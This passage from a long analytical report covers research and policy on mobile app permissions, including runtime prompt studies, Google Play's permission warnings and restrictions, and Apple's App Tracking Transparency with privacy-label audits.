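Only 15% of the apps in the PrivaDroid data explained any of their requests. Participants refused 7.1% of requests that came with an explanation and 15.4% of those without one. The difference held after Cao and colleagues controlled for factors including country, age, education, permission type and attitudes to privacy.

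PrivaDroid, though, counted a refusal only when Android's own prompt appeared. Many apps put their explanation in a separate message with a "Not now" button, and a user who pressed it might never reach the prompt. Cao and colleagues checked the English messages by hand and found 540 such early refusals. They left these refusals out of the rates because only 15% of apps behaved this way, but those are the apps that gave explanations.

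If 7.1% of the 1,804 explained requests in the data ended in refusal, that is about 128 refusals. Adding the 540 makes 668 refusals out of 2,344 requests, or 28%, well above the 15.4% for unexplained requests. This estimate is rough because some of the 540 came from web pages in a browser, some apps may have shown the prompt anyway, and the count omits other languages. Still, the fall from 15.4% to 7.1% describes only the people who reached the prompt, and some of those who objected had already left.

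Elbitar and colleagues avoided this problem with an experiment. They built mock-ups of 30 apps, each in four versions, which requested permission either at launch or when the user reached the feature, with or without a reason. Each of 473 American participants tried four apps and said whether they would grant the request. They granted 74% of requests made at launch without a reason and 92% of those made at the feature with one. Giving a reason multiplied the odds of a grant by 2.7, and waiting until the user reached the feature multiplied them by 1.5. The participants had no real data at stake, but the groups were comparable, and nobody could drop out when shown the explanation.

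The explanations had an effect even though participants, when asked afterwards, recalled them correctly only 49% of the time, and 37% of participants thought the operating system had written them. The effect was the same when the researchers repeated their analysis using only people who had recalled at least one explanation, so people who read the reasons do respond to them. It is harder to say whether the others responded to the reason or only to a polite message that seemed to come from Android.

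Many real explanations were poor. Elbitar and colleagues found that about half of the explanations in popular apps gave no reason beyond the app needing the permission, for example to "work perfectly". Cao and colleagues cite an analysis of about 83,000 Android apps in which fewer than a quarter explained their requests, and a significant proportion of the explanations gave the wrong purpose. Neither experiment nor field study tested false explanations. If they work as well as true ones, an app can increase consent by misdescribing how it uses data.

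### Informed consent or habit

People granted about five requests in six. They may have considered each request and mostly found it reasonable, or they may have pressed "Allow" out of habit.

Habit does not fully explain how people responded to permission requests, because the circumstances of a request made a large difference. In Cao and colleagues' surveys, participants refused 26.9% of the requests they had not expected and 12.2% of those they had. Participants reported their expectations after deciding, so some may have adjusted their memory to fit their decision. In a separate survey at installation, which avoids that problem, the difference was smaller but in the same direction. People refused 14.2% of requests for permissions they had not predicted and 10.2% of requests for those they had.

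People also learned what an app needed by using it. Of 4,892 decisions with both surveys, 1,233 concerned a permission that the participant had not predicted at installation but expected by the time of the prompt. A permission list shown at installation could not have provided that context.

The reasons people gave also fit this reading. The most common reasons for refusing a permission were that they could grant it later (27%), that they did not use the feature (25%), and that the app should not need it (23%). In the last two cases, users were in effect applying the principle of least privilege. The most common reason for granting a permission was wanting a feature that needed it (37%). Few participants said they just wanted the prompt to go away, although people may be reluctant to admit this.

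The low number of prompts is another reason to doubt that habit explains everything. Participants made about 21 decisions each in 30 days. It is unclear from a monthly average whether they grew less careful over time, but prompts at that rate are a much weaker source of habit than the constant interruptions Google had worried about.

The same surveys also give reason to doubt that consent was informed. Participants had not expected 28% of the requests, yet they granted 73% of those, so about one decision in five approved an unexpected request. In an earlier study, Wijesekera and colleagues monitored people's phones for a week and then showed them what their apps had collected. According to Cao and colleagues, those participants said they would be more likely to refuse permissions they did not expect, but the survey participants granted most such requests.

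Many people also agreed to more than they wanted. After 24% of grants, participants said they would have preferred to grant access temporarily, an option most phones did not yet offer. They felt comfortable with only 36% of those grants, and with just 53% of the grants for which they did not want a temporary option. On the few phones running Android 10, which let users limit location access to times when the app was open, users chose that limit for two thirds of location grants. The refusal rate was 17%, close to the 15% on older versions. A low refusal rate can therefore hide considerable reluctance when users can only allow or deny access.

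Studies also show a gap between what people approve and what they get. Akanji and colleagues cite work in which users later regretted many of the permissions they had granted. They also cite a study by Almuhimedi and colleagues in which people did not know how often their apps read their location and were surprised when they saw the logs. A person can understand why a weather app wants their location without knowing that the app will read it hundreds of times a week.

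Mayya and Viswanathan found that developers who upgraded late cut more non-essential requests than those who upgraded early, and infer that users had by then learned to refuse them. This evidence is indirect, because they observed what apps requested but not what users decided. The fall in American refusals of location, phone and camera access is evidence against their inference.

These decisions suggest that users say yes by default and make exceptions when something seems out of place. They give prompts more attention than they ever gave the permission list. A developer still has a good chance of getting access that the user did not expect, and a better chance if the app asks at the right moment and gives a reason, even a false one.

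## Store warnings, bans and narrower access, 2017–2026

Runtime prompts left the decision with users, who approved about five requests in six. From 2017 Google also put pressure on developers through its app store, at first with advice they could ignore. By 2026 it was deciding which kinds of app could request access to text messages, photos or contacts.

### A warning drawn from similar apps

In August 2017 Google added a privacy warning to the Pre-Launch Report, which shows developers automated test results before they publish an app on Google Play. The warning appeared if an app requested a permission that almost no similar app requested. *Reducing Permission Requests in Mobile Apps* (Peddinti, Bilogrevic and colleagues, 2019) describes how the warning works and how developers responded. The researchers all worked at Google and used store data that outsiders cannot check.

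The store's own categories were too broad for this comparison, since "Travel and Local" holds both navigation apps and hotel-booking apps. The researchers instead used word2vec, which learns a list of numbers, or vector, for each word in a body of text and gives similar vectors to words that often occur near each other. They gave every app its own made-up word and put it at the start of each sentence of the app's description, which they translated into English where necessary. They also added a line naming the ten apps most closely related to it, based on which suggestions people clicked while browsing the store. After training, each app had a vector of 200 numbers, close to the vectors of apps with similar descriptions and audiences.

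The distance between two apps with vectors a and b is

1 − (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

which is 0 when the vectors point the same way and grows as they diverge. The nearest app to Gmail was another email app, at 0.41. A messaging app was at 0.68 and a chess app at 0.85. To test the method, 17 Google employees rated the similarity of paired apps without knowing how the researchers had chosen each pair. Pairs from the new method averaged 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.51 for an older method that used descriptions alone.

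The 150 to 200 nearest apps form an app's peer group. If n is the number of peers and c is the number of peers that request a certain permission, the developer gets a warning when

c / n < X

Google set the warning threshold at 1% of an app's peers and raised it to 3% in September 2018. An app with 200 peers triggers a warning if at most one of them requests the same permission under the 1% threshold, or at most five under the 3% threshold.

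This method estimates N, the access a task needs, from what similar apps manage without. It works badly when developers of similar apps request the same unnecessary permission. If six of the 200 apps nearest to the weather app request contacts because they carry the same advertising library, the weather app's developer gets no warning about contacts. Peddinti and colleagues say the method misses unnecessary permissions that more than 97% of peers request, but under their formula it misses any that at least 3% of peers request. The warning was therefore unlikely to affect location requests made for advertising, which were common among free apps.

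### What developers did after the warning

Between August 2017 and February 2019, Google issued warnings about 28,446 permissions in 19,215 apps. Of those apps, 11,289 (59%) later removed at least one permission.

Developers removed only 5,725 of the permissions that the warnings named, or 20%. Even if each of those came from a different app, about half of the 11,289 apps must have dropped only permissions that no warning had mentioned. Peddinti and colleagues suggest that the warning led developers to review all the permissions they requested. Some developers would have removed permissions without a warning, and two comparison groups give an idea of how many.

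| Group | Apps | Removed at least one permission | Average removed per app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual request, warned | 19,215 | 59% | 2.7 |
| Unusual request, not warned | about 12,000 | 45% | 1.7 |
| No unusual request, not warned | more than 1 million | 9% | 0.3 |

The 9% rate is a poor baseline because apps with no unusual requests had less to remove. The warning added 14 percentage points to the 45% rate, so it accounts for roughly a quarter of the apps that removed something.

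Even that estimate is probably high, because Google did not assign the warnings at random. Developers in the 45% group got no warning because they did not receive the Pre-Launch Report. Developers who put their apps through Google's tests may well release updates more often, and a developer can remove a permission only by releasing an update. The paper's statistical tests show that the groups differ by more than chance, but not that the warning caused the difference.

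Developers removed 65% of the flagged requests to list the accounts on a phone, but only 7% of the flagged camera requests. Half of the removals came within three months, and a quarter came in the next version. In addition, 3,758 developers removed a total of 60,993 permissions from other apps that had received no warning. Peddinti and colleagues give no comparison figure for these removals, so it is unclear how many the warning caused.

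The researchers report that the removals affected more than 55 billion app installs. They got this figure by adding up the install counts of the apps that removed a permission. The sum assumes that every user updated, counts a phone once for each such app on it, and includes removals that would have happened without a warning. The researchers had no data from users' phones, so they could not tell how many people had ever granted the permissions or whether the apps had used them.

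The warning also told developers that unnecessary permissions could affect an app's visibility in the store. In the model of the developer's choice, this was a mild version of the penalty that was missing when Android users granted permissions at install. Google still left the decision to the developer, whose app might have "a feature unlike all of its peers", according to Google's *Helping Developers with Permission Requests* (2020).

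### The ban on reading texts and call logs

In October 2018, Google (2018) stopped leaving access to text messages and call logs up to developers. Only the user's default messaging app could read text messages, and only the default phone app could read the call log. The call log was also the permission most strongly linked to developers delaying runtime prompts.

Google emailed developers whose apps already had these permissions and gave them 90 days to remove them or file a declaration form explaining why they needed them. In January 2019 it began removing apps whose developers had done neither. Developers who filed the form had until 9 March to get approval or drop the permissions. Bankhead (2019), in *Reminder SMS/Call Log Policy Changes*, lists what Google's reviewers considered:

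- whether an average user would understand why this type of app needs full access
- how much the feature benefits users
- how important the permission is to the app's main function
- the risk if every app with the same use had this access
- whether a narrower way to provide the feature exists

The fourth test concerns a whole class of apps, so a careful developer could fail it because of what other developers might do with the same access.

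Google had narrower substitutes for the most common uses. Many apps read text messages only to get a login code, and for these Google offered an interface that gives an app its own verification message without access to the inbox. Apps could also draft a text and open it in the user's messaging app for the user to send. Bankhead, who ran product management for Google Play, wrote that tens of thousands of developers had already changed their apps or applied for an exception.

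A year later, Ahn (2020), a Google product manager, reported in *How we fought bad apps and malicious developers in 2019* that the number of apps accessing text-message and call-log data had fallen by 98%. He said the remaining 2% needed the data for their main function. The fall is so large that the rule almost certainly caused most of it, but Ahn gives neither the number of apps nor the dates he compared. He also doesn't separate apps that dropped the permission from apps that left the store. Access to the data may have fallen by less than 98%, because default messaging and phone apps, which are among the most widely used, kept their permissions.

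There is little outside evidence on whether the ban worked. Akanji and colleagues found that apps silently gained text-message or call-log permissions through updates 155 times in 2020, 80% fewer than in 2017. This drop is consistent with the ban working, but Android 9 had also moved call-log permissions from the phone group into their own group, so some additions that were once silent now needed a prompt. The figure can't separate the effects of the two changes. The collection also includes apps from other stores, where Google's rule did not apply.

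### Useful apps that lost features

Cerberus, an app for finding lost or stolen phones, let owners control a missing phone by text message, even without an internet connection. Google rejected the app's request for an exception to its SMS and call permission policy. The developer removed the permissions, which ended the text commands, alerts and call backups, according to Android Police's *Google's new SMS and call permission policy is crippling apps* (2019). Google later listed phone-security apps among the prohibited uses on the form. XDA Developers' *Google will remove unapproved apps that use call log/SMS permissions* also names ACR Call Recorder among the apps at risk.

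Google at first refused to exempt Tasker, a phone automation app, from its SMS and call log restrictions, but later added automation apps to its list of exceptions and approved it, according to XDA Developers' *Google's restrictions on SMS/Call Log permissions*. Android Police attributes the reversal to Tasker's size and the attention it attracted, and reports that Google turned down smaller apps that also fit the published exceptions. By early January 2019, a complaint thread on Google's issue tracker had more than 620 comments.

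Accounts of the review process conflict. Bankhead wrote that global teams carefully reviewed each submission and applied the same criteria to Google's own apps, while Android Police blamed automated refusals. Neither gives the number of refusals or successful appeals, so nobody outside Google can work out how often it refused apps that met its rules. Google added approved uses during the 90 days in response to developers' complaints, which suggests the original list was too short.

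### Pickers and one-time access

A ban disrupts an app less when the app can provide the same feature with less access. Suppose the weather app lets people send a storm warning to a friend. Under the old model, it would request permission to read contacts, and one "Allow" would give the app and its advertising library access to the whole address book. With a picker, Android shows the contact list in a window it controls. The user taps one friend, and the app receives only that friend's details without ever holding the contacts permission.

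Pickers also make excess access easier to judge. A reviewer only has to ask whether the picker could do the job, instead of deciding whether sharing a forecast is a good enough reason to read contacts. Google built its recent store rules around this question, as its *Understanding Restricted Permissions with minimum scope alternatives* explains.

| Data | Narrower route | Who may keep broad access | Rule takes effect |
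|---|---|---|---|
| Photos and videos | Photo picker | Apps that manage all of a user's photos, such as galleries, or that the picker cannot serve | 28 May 2025 for all developers |
| Contacts | Contact picker, or Android's sharing menu | Apps that cannot provide their main function without it | 28 October 2026, for apps that target Android 17 or later |
| Precise location | A button that shares location for one action | Apps that need precise location continuously | 27 January 2027 |

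Developers who want to keep broad access must file a declaration, as they did for text messages. An app with its own photo or contact picker gets no automatic exception, because it would have to read all of the user's photos or contacts to display them.

The contacts rule leaves two large gaps. First, Android's contact picker works only on Android 17 and later, and the rule applies only to apps that target those versions, so developers can delay the change by keeping an older target, as many did with runtime prompts. They will eventually have to switch if Google keeps raising the store's minimum target version. Second, Google lists server-side friend matching, in which a service uploads a user's address book to find people the user knows, among the uses that typically need full access. A social network could therefore still pass review for one of the largest uses of contact data.

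Android 17 also lets an app specify which details it wants, such as a phone number without a postal address, according to Malwarebytes' *Android 17 ends all-or-nothing access to your contacts*. Apps with permission to edit contacts can still change all of them. Schenck (2026), in *Android is locking down permissions*, reports that Google plans to separate single edits from bulk edits, starting with an update to Android 17 due by the end of 2026.

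Google first limited when and how precisely apps could access location, then narrowed the request itself. Android came to let users choose between precise and approximate location, and allow access once, only while the app is open, or not at all. Solanki and colleagues explain that the "while open" option stops an app from reading location unnoticed in the background. An earlier version of Android had stopped apps from using the camera and microphone in the background without notifying the user.

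In Android 17, a user can press a location button inside an app, for example to find a nearby shop, and share their precise position for that action alone. Under Google's *Boosting user privacy and business protection with updated Play policies*, apps that target Android 17 must use the button for one-time precise location. Developers who want continuous precise access must explain why neither the button nor approximate location would be enough. According to Guyot's *Android 17* (2026), Google Play will require this explanation from 27 January 2027.

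Google has published figures for warnings and rejections, but none of these policy pages includes the number of apps that replaced a broad permission with a picker. The best evidence that people want narrower access is still the PrivaDroid study, in which users who had the option limited two thirds of location grants to times when the app was open.

Android 13 replaced the single permission for stored files with separate ones for images, video and audio. Akanji and colleagues found that the number of storage permissions apps gained silently fell from 2,985 to 1,073 in 2022, then rose to 8,159 in 2023. They point out that the old permission stayed in the same group as the new ones, so an app with access to images could add the old permission without a prompt.

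The jump may overstate the problem because the method flags any new permission in a group the app already uses. A developer who complied with Android 13 by adding the images permission alongside the old one could count as gaining access. But on Android 16, an app with access to photos can still add access to videos in an update without asking the user. Pickers do not change this, since the grouping rule still applies to every app that holds a permission.

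### Fewer apps stopped for excessive access

Google also reviews every app before publication. It stated that in 2025 it ran more than 10,000 safety checks on each app and kept 255,000 apps from getting excessive access to sensitive data, compared with 1.3 million in 2024.

| Google's reported total | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apps kept from excessive access to sensitive data | 1.3 million | 255,000 | −80% |
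| Apps blocked for breaking store policy | 2.36 million | 1.75 million | −26% |
| Developer accounts banned | 158,000 | 80,000 | −49% |

Google attributes the fall to its own measures, arguing that identity checks, testing requirements and mandatory checks before review have discouraged bad developers and that its tools have helped honest ones request less access. If that is right, fewer developers are trying to get excessive access.

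The fall may also come from Google catching problems earlier. Android Studio, the program most developers use to write Android apps, now comments on sensitive permissions as they write the code, and other checks flag improper permission use before submission. A developer who fixes the request at that stage may never be counted in the total. This would be an improvement, but it would not show that developers had become less inclined to ask for sensitive permissions.

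Another possibility is that the 2024 total was unusually high. A new store rule applies to years of existing apps at once, and the total falls once that backlog is cleared. Google announced the photo and video rule in October 2023, and developers without an extension had to comply earlier than the final deadline of May 2025. That would put part of the backlog in 2024, though the final deadline should also have added cases to 2025.

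Google could also have changed what it counts or how strictly it enforces its rules, since its report doesn't define "excessive access". A drop in the number of apps submitted is a weaker explanation, because the total number of blocked apps fell by only a quarter. Over a longer period, blocked submissions rose from 790,000 in 2019 to 1.75 million in 2025, as Google improved its detection and added rules.

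Earlier checks and a cleared backlog together seem the most likely explanation, but the totals are not enough to confirm it. Google would have to publish the number of apps that requested sensitive access and the share it refused. Without those figures, the 80% fall is poor evidence that apps on users' phones collect less data.

### Verified developers and apps from outside the store

Google Play's permission rules do not cover sideloaded apps, which people install from a website, a message or another source outside an app store. In 185 markets, however, Google's Play Protect scanner blocks an app that comes from a web browser or messaging app if it requests sensitive permissions that criminals often use for fraud. Google reported 266 million blocked installation attempts in 2025, involving 872,000 different apps. One person may make several attempts, so the figure does not show how many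 people the block protected.

Developer verification goes further by requiring the people behind an app to identify themselves. In *Android developer verification*, Matthew Forsythe (2026), who runs product management for Android app safety at Google, wrote that it would stop criminals from hiding behind anonymity. He also cited Google's finding of over 90 times more malware from sideloaded sources than on Google Play. That comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from anonymity, because Google Play also reviews, tests and removes apps.

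Google opened developer verification to all developers in March 2026. Since 30 September, apps from seven participating stores in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand have had to come from verified developers (Keverenge, *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here*, 2026). The stores include Samsung's Galaxy Store and those of Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo (Google, *Android developer verification*, 2026). The worldwide rollout begins in January 2027 and will extend over several months to every source of apps on certified devices, the phones and tablets that Google has approved to run its services.

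Users will still be able to install unregistered apps, but with more effort. *Android's controversial sideloading rules go global in January* (Simons, 2026) describes the procedure. The user turns on an option in Android's developer settings, confirms that nobody is pressuring them, restarts the phone and waits 24 hours. They can then allow unverified apps for seven days or indefinitely. The delay makes it harder for a scammer to talk someone through an installation in one phone call. Experienced users can also install an app from a computer with a developer tool.

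Keep Android Open, a campaign against the rule, overstates the restriction when it warns that Google will block every app whose developer has not registered, with "no opt-out", since users can follow the procedure above. The campaign has a stronger case about small developers, especially those who publish free software outside the big stores. They must now register with Google or ask every new user to change a security setting and wait a day.

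Pogorelec (2026), in *Android developer verification will reach every install source*, reports a concession to students and hobbyists, who can skip the fee and the identity check if they share their apps with no more than 50 devices, a limit Google raised from 20. Google also says that registered apps account for over 99% of installs, but a large number of rarely installed apps could still be unregistered.

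Verification does not limit what an app can request. A verified weather app can still ask for contacts and location, subject to the rules of the store that carries it. But getting caught has more serious consequences, because a banned developer will find it harder to return under another name. By early December 2026, the verification rule had been in force for about two months in four countries.

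## Tracking consent, privacy labels and workarounds, 2019–2026

Store rules such as Google's ban on reading texts and call logs reduced the number of apps that held the restricted permissions. But refusing a permission protects the data only if the app has no other way to get it, and developers who depend on advertising revenue have a reason to look for one. Moving data collection to a route that a new rule does not cover is called displacement. Researchers could not detect it by counting permission requests, so they had to examine what apps sent over the internet.

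### Data sent without the permission

For *50 Ways to Leak Your Data* (2019), Reardon, Feal and colleagues downloaded 252,864 versions of 88,113 popular apps from the US Google Play Store. They ran each version for ten minutes on a phone with a modified copy of Android 6, while a program made random taps and swipes. They recorded the network traffic, decrypted what they could, and searched it for location data and identifiers that single out a phone. When an app sent data that its permissions did not cover, they reverse-engineered it to find out how it got the data, then searched every app in the collection for the same code.

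This test finds access that software uses without having requested it (U minus R). Stowaway would have missed it because it looked only for access that was requested but not used.

Some apps without the required permission read the data from a place that Android had left unguarded. Others relied on a second app, which had the permission and saved the data where they could read it. About 60 apps did one or the other during testing, and more than 12,000 contained code that could. The first count misses anything that the tests' random taps did not trigger, while the second includes apps that may never run the code. Most of the code came from third-party libraries, so many developers may not have known about it.

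Google paid the researchers a bounty for reporting the gaps. Reardon, Feal and colleagues (2021) report in a Spanish-language summary that Google responded with several changes in Android 10. A platform can close technical gaps like these once somebody finds them, but Apple's next rule depended much more on developers obeying it.

### What Apple's prompt blocks

App Tracking Transparency arrived with iOS 14.5 on 26 April 2021. An app that wants to track its user must show a standard prompt with two buttons, one to allow tracking and one that reads "Ask App Not to Track". The developer writes only a short explanation, which appears between Apple's text and the buttons.

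When a user refuses tracking, iOS technically blocks only the app's access to the Identifier for Advertisers (IDFA), a random number that is otherwise the same for every app on the phone. If a weather app and a shoe shop's app both sent this number to the same advertising company, along with what the user had done, the company could match the two records and show shoe advertisements next to the forecast. After a refusal, iOS gives the app a row of zeros instead.

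Apple relies on policy to stop developers from switching to another identifier or fingerprinting, which means recognising a phone by a combination of ordinary details such as its model, language and system version. iOS still gives apps those details, and a company can combine them on its own server, where Apple can't see what it does.

Kollnig, Shuba and colleagues (2022) point out in *Goodbye Tracking?* that Apple's definition of tracking leaves a lot out. An app tracks if it shares data with a data broker, or if it links its data with data from "other companies' apps, websites, or offline properties" for advertising purposes. A company that combines data from several of its own apps is therefore not tracking. Apple also exempts credit scoring.

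### Most people refused

Kollnig and colleagues cite early figures of 60% to 95% for the share of users who refused tracking. Kraft, Skiera and Koschella (2023) calculated in *Economic Impact of Opt-in versus Opt-out Requirements for Personal Data Usage* that companies could track 17.9% of American users after the change, down from 72.6%, according to PPC Land's *Apple ATT shifted 0.07% of apps to paid downloads four-year study finds*. Kesler, Skiera and colleagues (2024) found a higher share in *Existence, Antecedents and Consequences of Non-Compliance in Mobile App Markets*, which examined 852 popular apps, each available on both platforms, in 19 countries. In November 2023, 31% of the advertising traffic from the average iPhone version carried a device identifier, compared with 78% from the Android version.

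These measures differ because an advertiser gets no identifier whether the user refuses or the app never asks. Even so, users refused tracking far more often than they refused Android prompts in the PrivaDroid study, where they turned down about one request in six. A likely reason is that tracking gives the user no visible feature. Someone who refuses a map app their location loses some of what the app can do, but Apple does not let developers withhold features from people who refuse tracking.

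DeGiulio, Lee and Birrell (2021), in *Ask App Not to Track*, tested whether developers could get more users to allow tracking by wording their requests better. Of the 200 most popular free iPhone apps, they found that 91 asked to track, and about half of these stressed the benefits of agreeing, such as better advertisements. They then built a news app with a copy of Apple's prompt and had 950 people install it, each seeing one of nine versions.

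| Version of the request | Agreed to tracking |
|---|---|
| Data shared for advertisements outside the app | 35.7% |
| Data used to choose better articles | 50.0% |
| Positive wording | 42.3% |
| Negative wording | 42.2% |

Only the stated purpose made a significant difference. Threatening to charge for the app did not, and neither did showing a page that prepared users for the question. DeGiulio and colleagues conclude that Apple's standard format protects people from persuasive design, but the experiment supports this only for large effects. With about 105 people per version, the difference between two versions had to reach roughly 13 percentage points to be significant, and a difference of three points would matter to a developer with millions of users. The participants also came from a paid-task website and had no reason to keep the app, which may be why more of them agreed than users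 do in real-world settings.

The developer writes the purpose, so it is also the easiest part of the prompt to misstate. *ATTention Please!*, a study of 4,000 iPhone apps, found that 59% of tracking prompts misled users, offered them an incentive to agree, used confusing terms or left out the purpose. Some of the 114 people in its user study could come to believe that refusing protected all their sensitive data, though Apple's prompt does much less.

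### The same apps before and after

To measure how much tracking changed, Kollnig and colleagues compared two versions of apps from the UK App Store, one from before iOS 14 and one updated to meet the new rules. They started with 1,759 apps and excluded 74 that failed to install or run, leaving 1,685. They opened each version on an iPhone for 30 seconds, without touching it, and recorded its traffic. The older versions ran on a phone that allowed tracking and the newer ones on a phone set to refuse it.

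| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Apps that sent the IDFA | 26.0% | none |
| Apps with at least one tracking library | 86.4% | 87.5% |
| Average tracking libraries per app | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| Average tracking domains contacted | 4.0 | 4.7 |
| Apps that sent the phone's model | 60.2% | 74.5% |
| Apps that sent the system version | 79.9% | 86.9% |
| Average permissions, excluding tracking | 4.3 | 4.7 |

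The technical block stopped every app from sending the IDFA. Nearly everything Apple restricted only by policy, or not at all, stayed the same or grew. The increases are weaker evidence of displacement than they look, because the study has no comparison group of Android apps and many apps might have sent more device details by 2021 anyway. Google also reorganised its analytics service in those years, which explains part of the rise in domains contacted. Companies that receive a phone's model and system version may use them to fix crashes.

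The evidence is much more direct for nine apps, which obtained a shared identifier from Umeng, a subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba. Umeng's servers computed the identifier from details of the phone. It served the same purpose as the IDFA and broke Apple's rules. Kollnig and colleagues told Apple in November 2021. In February 2022, some apps still fetched the identifier, while others contacted a new address and added a layer of encryption that stopped the researchers from reading the exchange. The researchers also tested about ten apps on iOS 15 and did not see the behaviour, which may mean that Apple had fixed it or that the sample was too small.

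The study detected fingerprinting in about one app in 190. The true number is probably higher, because outsiders cannot see what happens on a company's server. Kollnig and colleagues expect large companies to cope best. A company with a popular sign-in service can recognise the same person in different apps by email address, while a small data broker that relied on the IDFA has no such substitute.

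### Lost income and new data

Less tracking made advertising less valuable. Meta expected to lose about $10 billion in revenue in the following year. *Evaluating The Impact of Privacy Regulation on E-Commerce Firms* (Aridor, Che and colleagues, 2024) found 37% lower click-through on the affected Meta advertisements and a 39% reduction in revenue for online shops that depended heavily on Meta. App developers, who sell advertising space, also reported revenue losses of around 25% to 30% or more, according to findings by Britain's competition authority cited by PPC Land.

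Many people expected developers to make up the difference by charging users. Kesler tested this in *The Impact of Apple's App Tracking Transparency on App Monetization* by comparing more than 580,000 iPhone apps with Google Play apps. A July 2026 revision, whose main results PPC Land reports, adds data for four years after the prompt. From February to December 2021, the new rule raised the share of apps with an upfront price by 0.071 percentage points and the share with in-app purchases by 0.104 points, or roughly 400 and 600 apps in a group of 583,834. The in-app purchase figure is less reliable because iPhone and Android apps were already diverging on that measure before April 2021.

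Kesler then looked for other ways developers might have adapted. More advertisements would probably have drawn complaints, but the share of one-star reviews mentioning advertisements did not rise in 2021. But among the iPhone apps from the original group that were still in the store in 2025, the share declaring any data collection rose from 16.9% to 40.9%, and the share declaring that they collected data linked to a person's identity rose from 10.4% to 24.1%.

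Developers seem to have switched from the advertising identifier to names and email addresses, and Kesler calls this the strongest evidence that they adapted. But the figures come from privacy labels, which only a minority of apps had in 2021 and 85% had by 2025. Some of the rise must be existing data collection that developers declared for the first time. Google Play had no equivalent label in 2021, so these figures also have no comparison group.

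A comparison between apps in July 2025 avoids part of this problem. Of the apps in the original group, 25% declared linked data, compared with 37% of the remaining apps, most of which had entered the store after the prompt. Contact details accounted for most of the difference. The labels don't show whether newer apps collected email addresses for tracking or because more of them sold subscriptions, which usually need an account.

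In *Did Apple's App Tracking Transparency Framework Harm the App Ecosystem?*, Cheyre, Leyden and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern in apps' code. After Apple introduced the prompt, developers used slightly fewer advertising libraries and slightly more libraries for sign-in and payments. The number of apps in the store fell at first because fewer new apps arrived, not because more left, but it soon recovered. A June 2026 revision concludes that the change did no lasting harm to the supply of apps and that developers adjusted to stronger privacy protection.

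Some data collection did end. Hueller, Novelli and colleagues studied nearly 1,000 health and fitness apps from 2018 to 2021 and found that those with the most connected data cut their connections significantly after the change. They argue that a connection to other apps and devices has a functional value, such as showing a runner's heart rate, and a commercial value, which the new rule reduced. Developers who had kept a connection mainly for its commercial value then had little reason to keep it. Reducing what data is worth can limit its collection even where no rule mentions it, as long as the same data does not sell elsewhere. Bian, Pagel and colleagues (2023), in *Consumer Surveillance and Financial Fraud*, also link the limits on tracking to fraud.

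### Labels that developers write themselves

Since December 2020 Apple has required developers to fill in a privacy label when they submit a new or updated app. The label appears on the app's store page and shows what data the app collects, whether that data is linked to the user, and whether the developer uses it for tracking. Google has a similar label called Data Safety. Neither label changes what an app can do. By mid-2026, 93% of apps in Apple's store had a label and 17% declared tracking, according to 42matters' *Daily Apple Privacy Stats and App Tracking Transparency*.

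Audits have found that many privacy labels are wrong. In the study by Kollnig and colleagues, 22.2% of the apps claimed to collect no data. Of these, 80.2% contained a tracking library, and 68.6%, or about 15% of all the apps studied, contacted a tracking company as soon as they opened. Only three of the apps that claimed to collect nothing were in the App Store charts, so the problem was mostly among obscure apps.

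Kesler and colleagues made a narrower check on popular apps, using records from a company that buys advertising space automatically. The records showed whether each offer of space included the user's device identifier. The researchers counted an app as non-compliant if its label denied sharing the identifier for advertising but more than 5% of its offers included it. By this test, 11.3% of iPhone apps and 28.8% of Android apps were non-compliant. The rate was four percentage points lower for users in the European Union.

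A false label of this kind is less serious on an iPhone than on Android. iOS hides the identifier from apps whose users refused tracking, so the affected users must have agreed to it in the prompt. Android has no such prompt, so a user who checked the label before installing would have had no later warning.

Six earlier audits that Kesler and colleagues list found non-compliance in between 16% and 88% of apps. Three compared labels with network traffic and three with privacy policies, which lawyers often write broadly enough to cover things the app never does. The range reflects differences between the tests more than differences between the apps. The narrow test of whether an app shares an advertising identifier is the most convincing, because sharing one is a commercial act that a developer would rarely do by accident.

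It also reports that, on iPhones in the United States, advertisers paid 74% more for a user they could identify. An app that can identify 60% of its users therefore earns 44.4% more than it would with no identifiers (0.6 × 1.74 + 0.4 × 1.00 = 1.444). Across all countries, non-compliant apps earned about 10% more on Apple's store and 70% more on Google's than they would have without sharing identifiers.

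Kesler and colleagues treat this as the reward for breaking the rule, which overstates it. A developer could have filled in the label honestly and still shared the identifier, so the false label gained only the users an honest one would have put off. Few people read the permission list, so that number may be small, which makes laziness a plausible cause of many false labels. Developers also often don't know what the libraries in their apps collect, which a store could check by scanning the apps.

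### Apple's case and its critics

Apple argues that people should decide whether companies may follow them from app to app. According to AppleInsider's *App Tracking Transparency under the gun by German antitrust investigators*, the company says its own method of measuring advertisements doesn't rely on cross-app tracking and so needs no consent. Apple also disputes that it profited from the change. In a report Apple paid for, the Columbia marketing professor Kinshuk Jerath called the claim that billions of advertising dollars had moved from companies like Meta to Apple "speculative". He argued that Apple's search advertisements were a small part of the mobile market and had been growing before the change (summarised in MacRumors' *Apple-Commissioned Report Says App Tracking Transparency Hasn't Significantly Benefitted Company*, 2022).

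Critics mainly complain that Apple wrote the rule and benefits from its wording. Mobile Dev Memo's *Apple forced to restructure ATT* objects to "clear self-preferencing" towards Apple's own advertising. Kollnig and colleagues found that the App Store app sent Apple the phone's serial number and an identifier tied to the user's account, neither of which a rival could get from an app. Apple's privacy policy allows it to use App Store activity to show advertisements to groups of at least 5,000 people. Apple's definition of tracking excludes all of this because the data never leaves the company.

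The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Cross-app tracking did fall, and Apple did gain an advantage, as did any other company with enough data of its own. Both effects follow from defining tracking as the use of data across companies. The web standards body W3C defines it as the use of data across contexts, so using a person's search history to choose advertisements in another service would count as tracking even if one company owned both. Under that definition, Apple would have had to ask its own users for consent too. *Balancing privacy and platform power in the mobile ecosystem*, a 2026 law article, warns that the present arrangement may lead to "walled gardens", closed systems that their owners control.

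European competition authorities have mostly sided with the critics on how Apple asks.

| Country | Date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| France | March 2025 | Fine of €150 million |
| Italy | December 2025 | Fine of €98.6 million |
| Germany | August 2026 | Binding commitments for seven years, monitored by a trustee |
| Poland | October 2026 | Order to change the framework |

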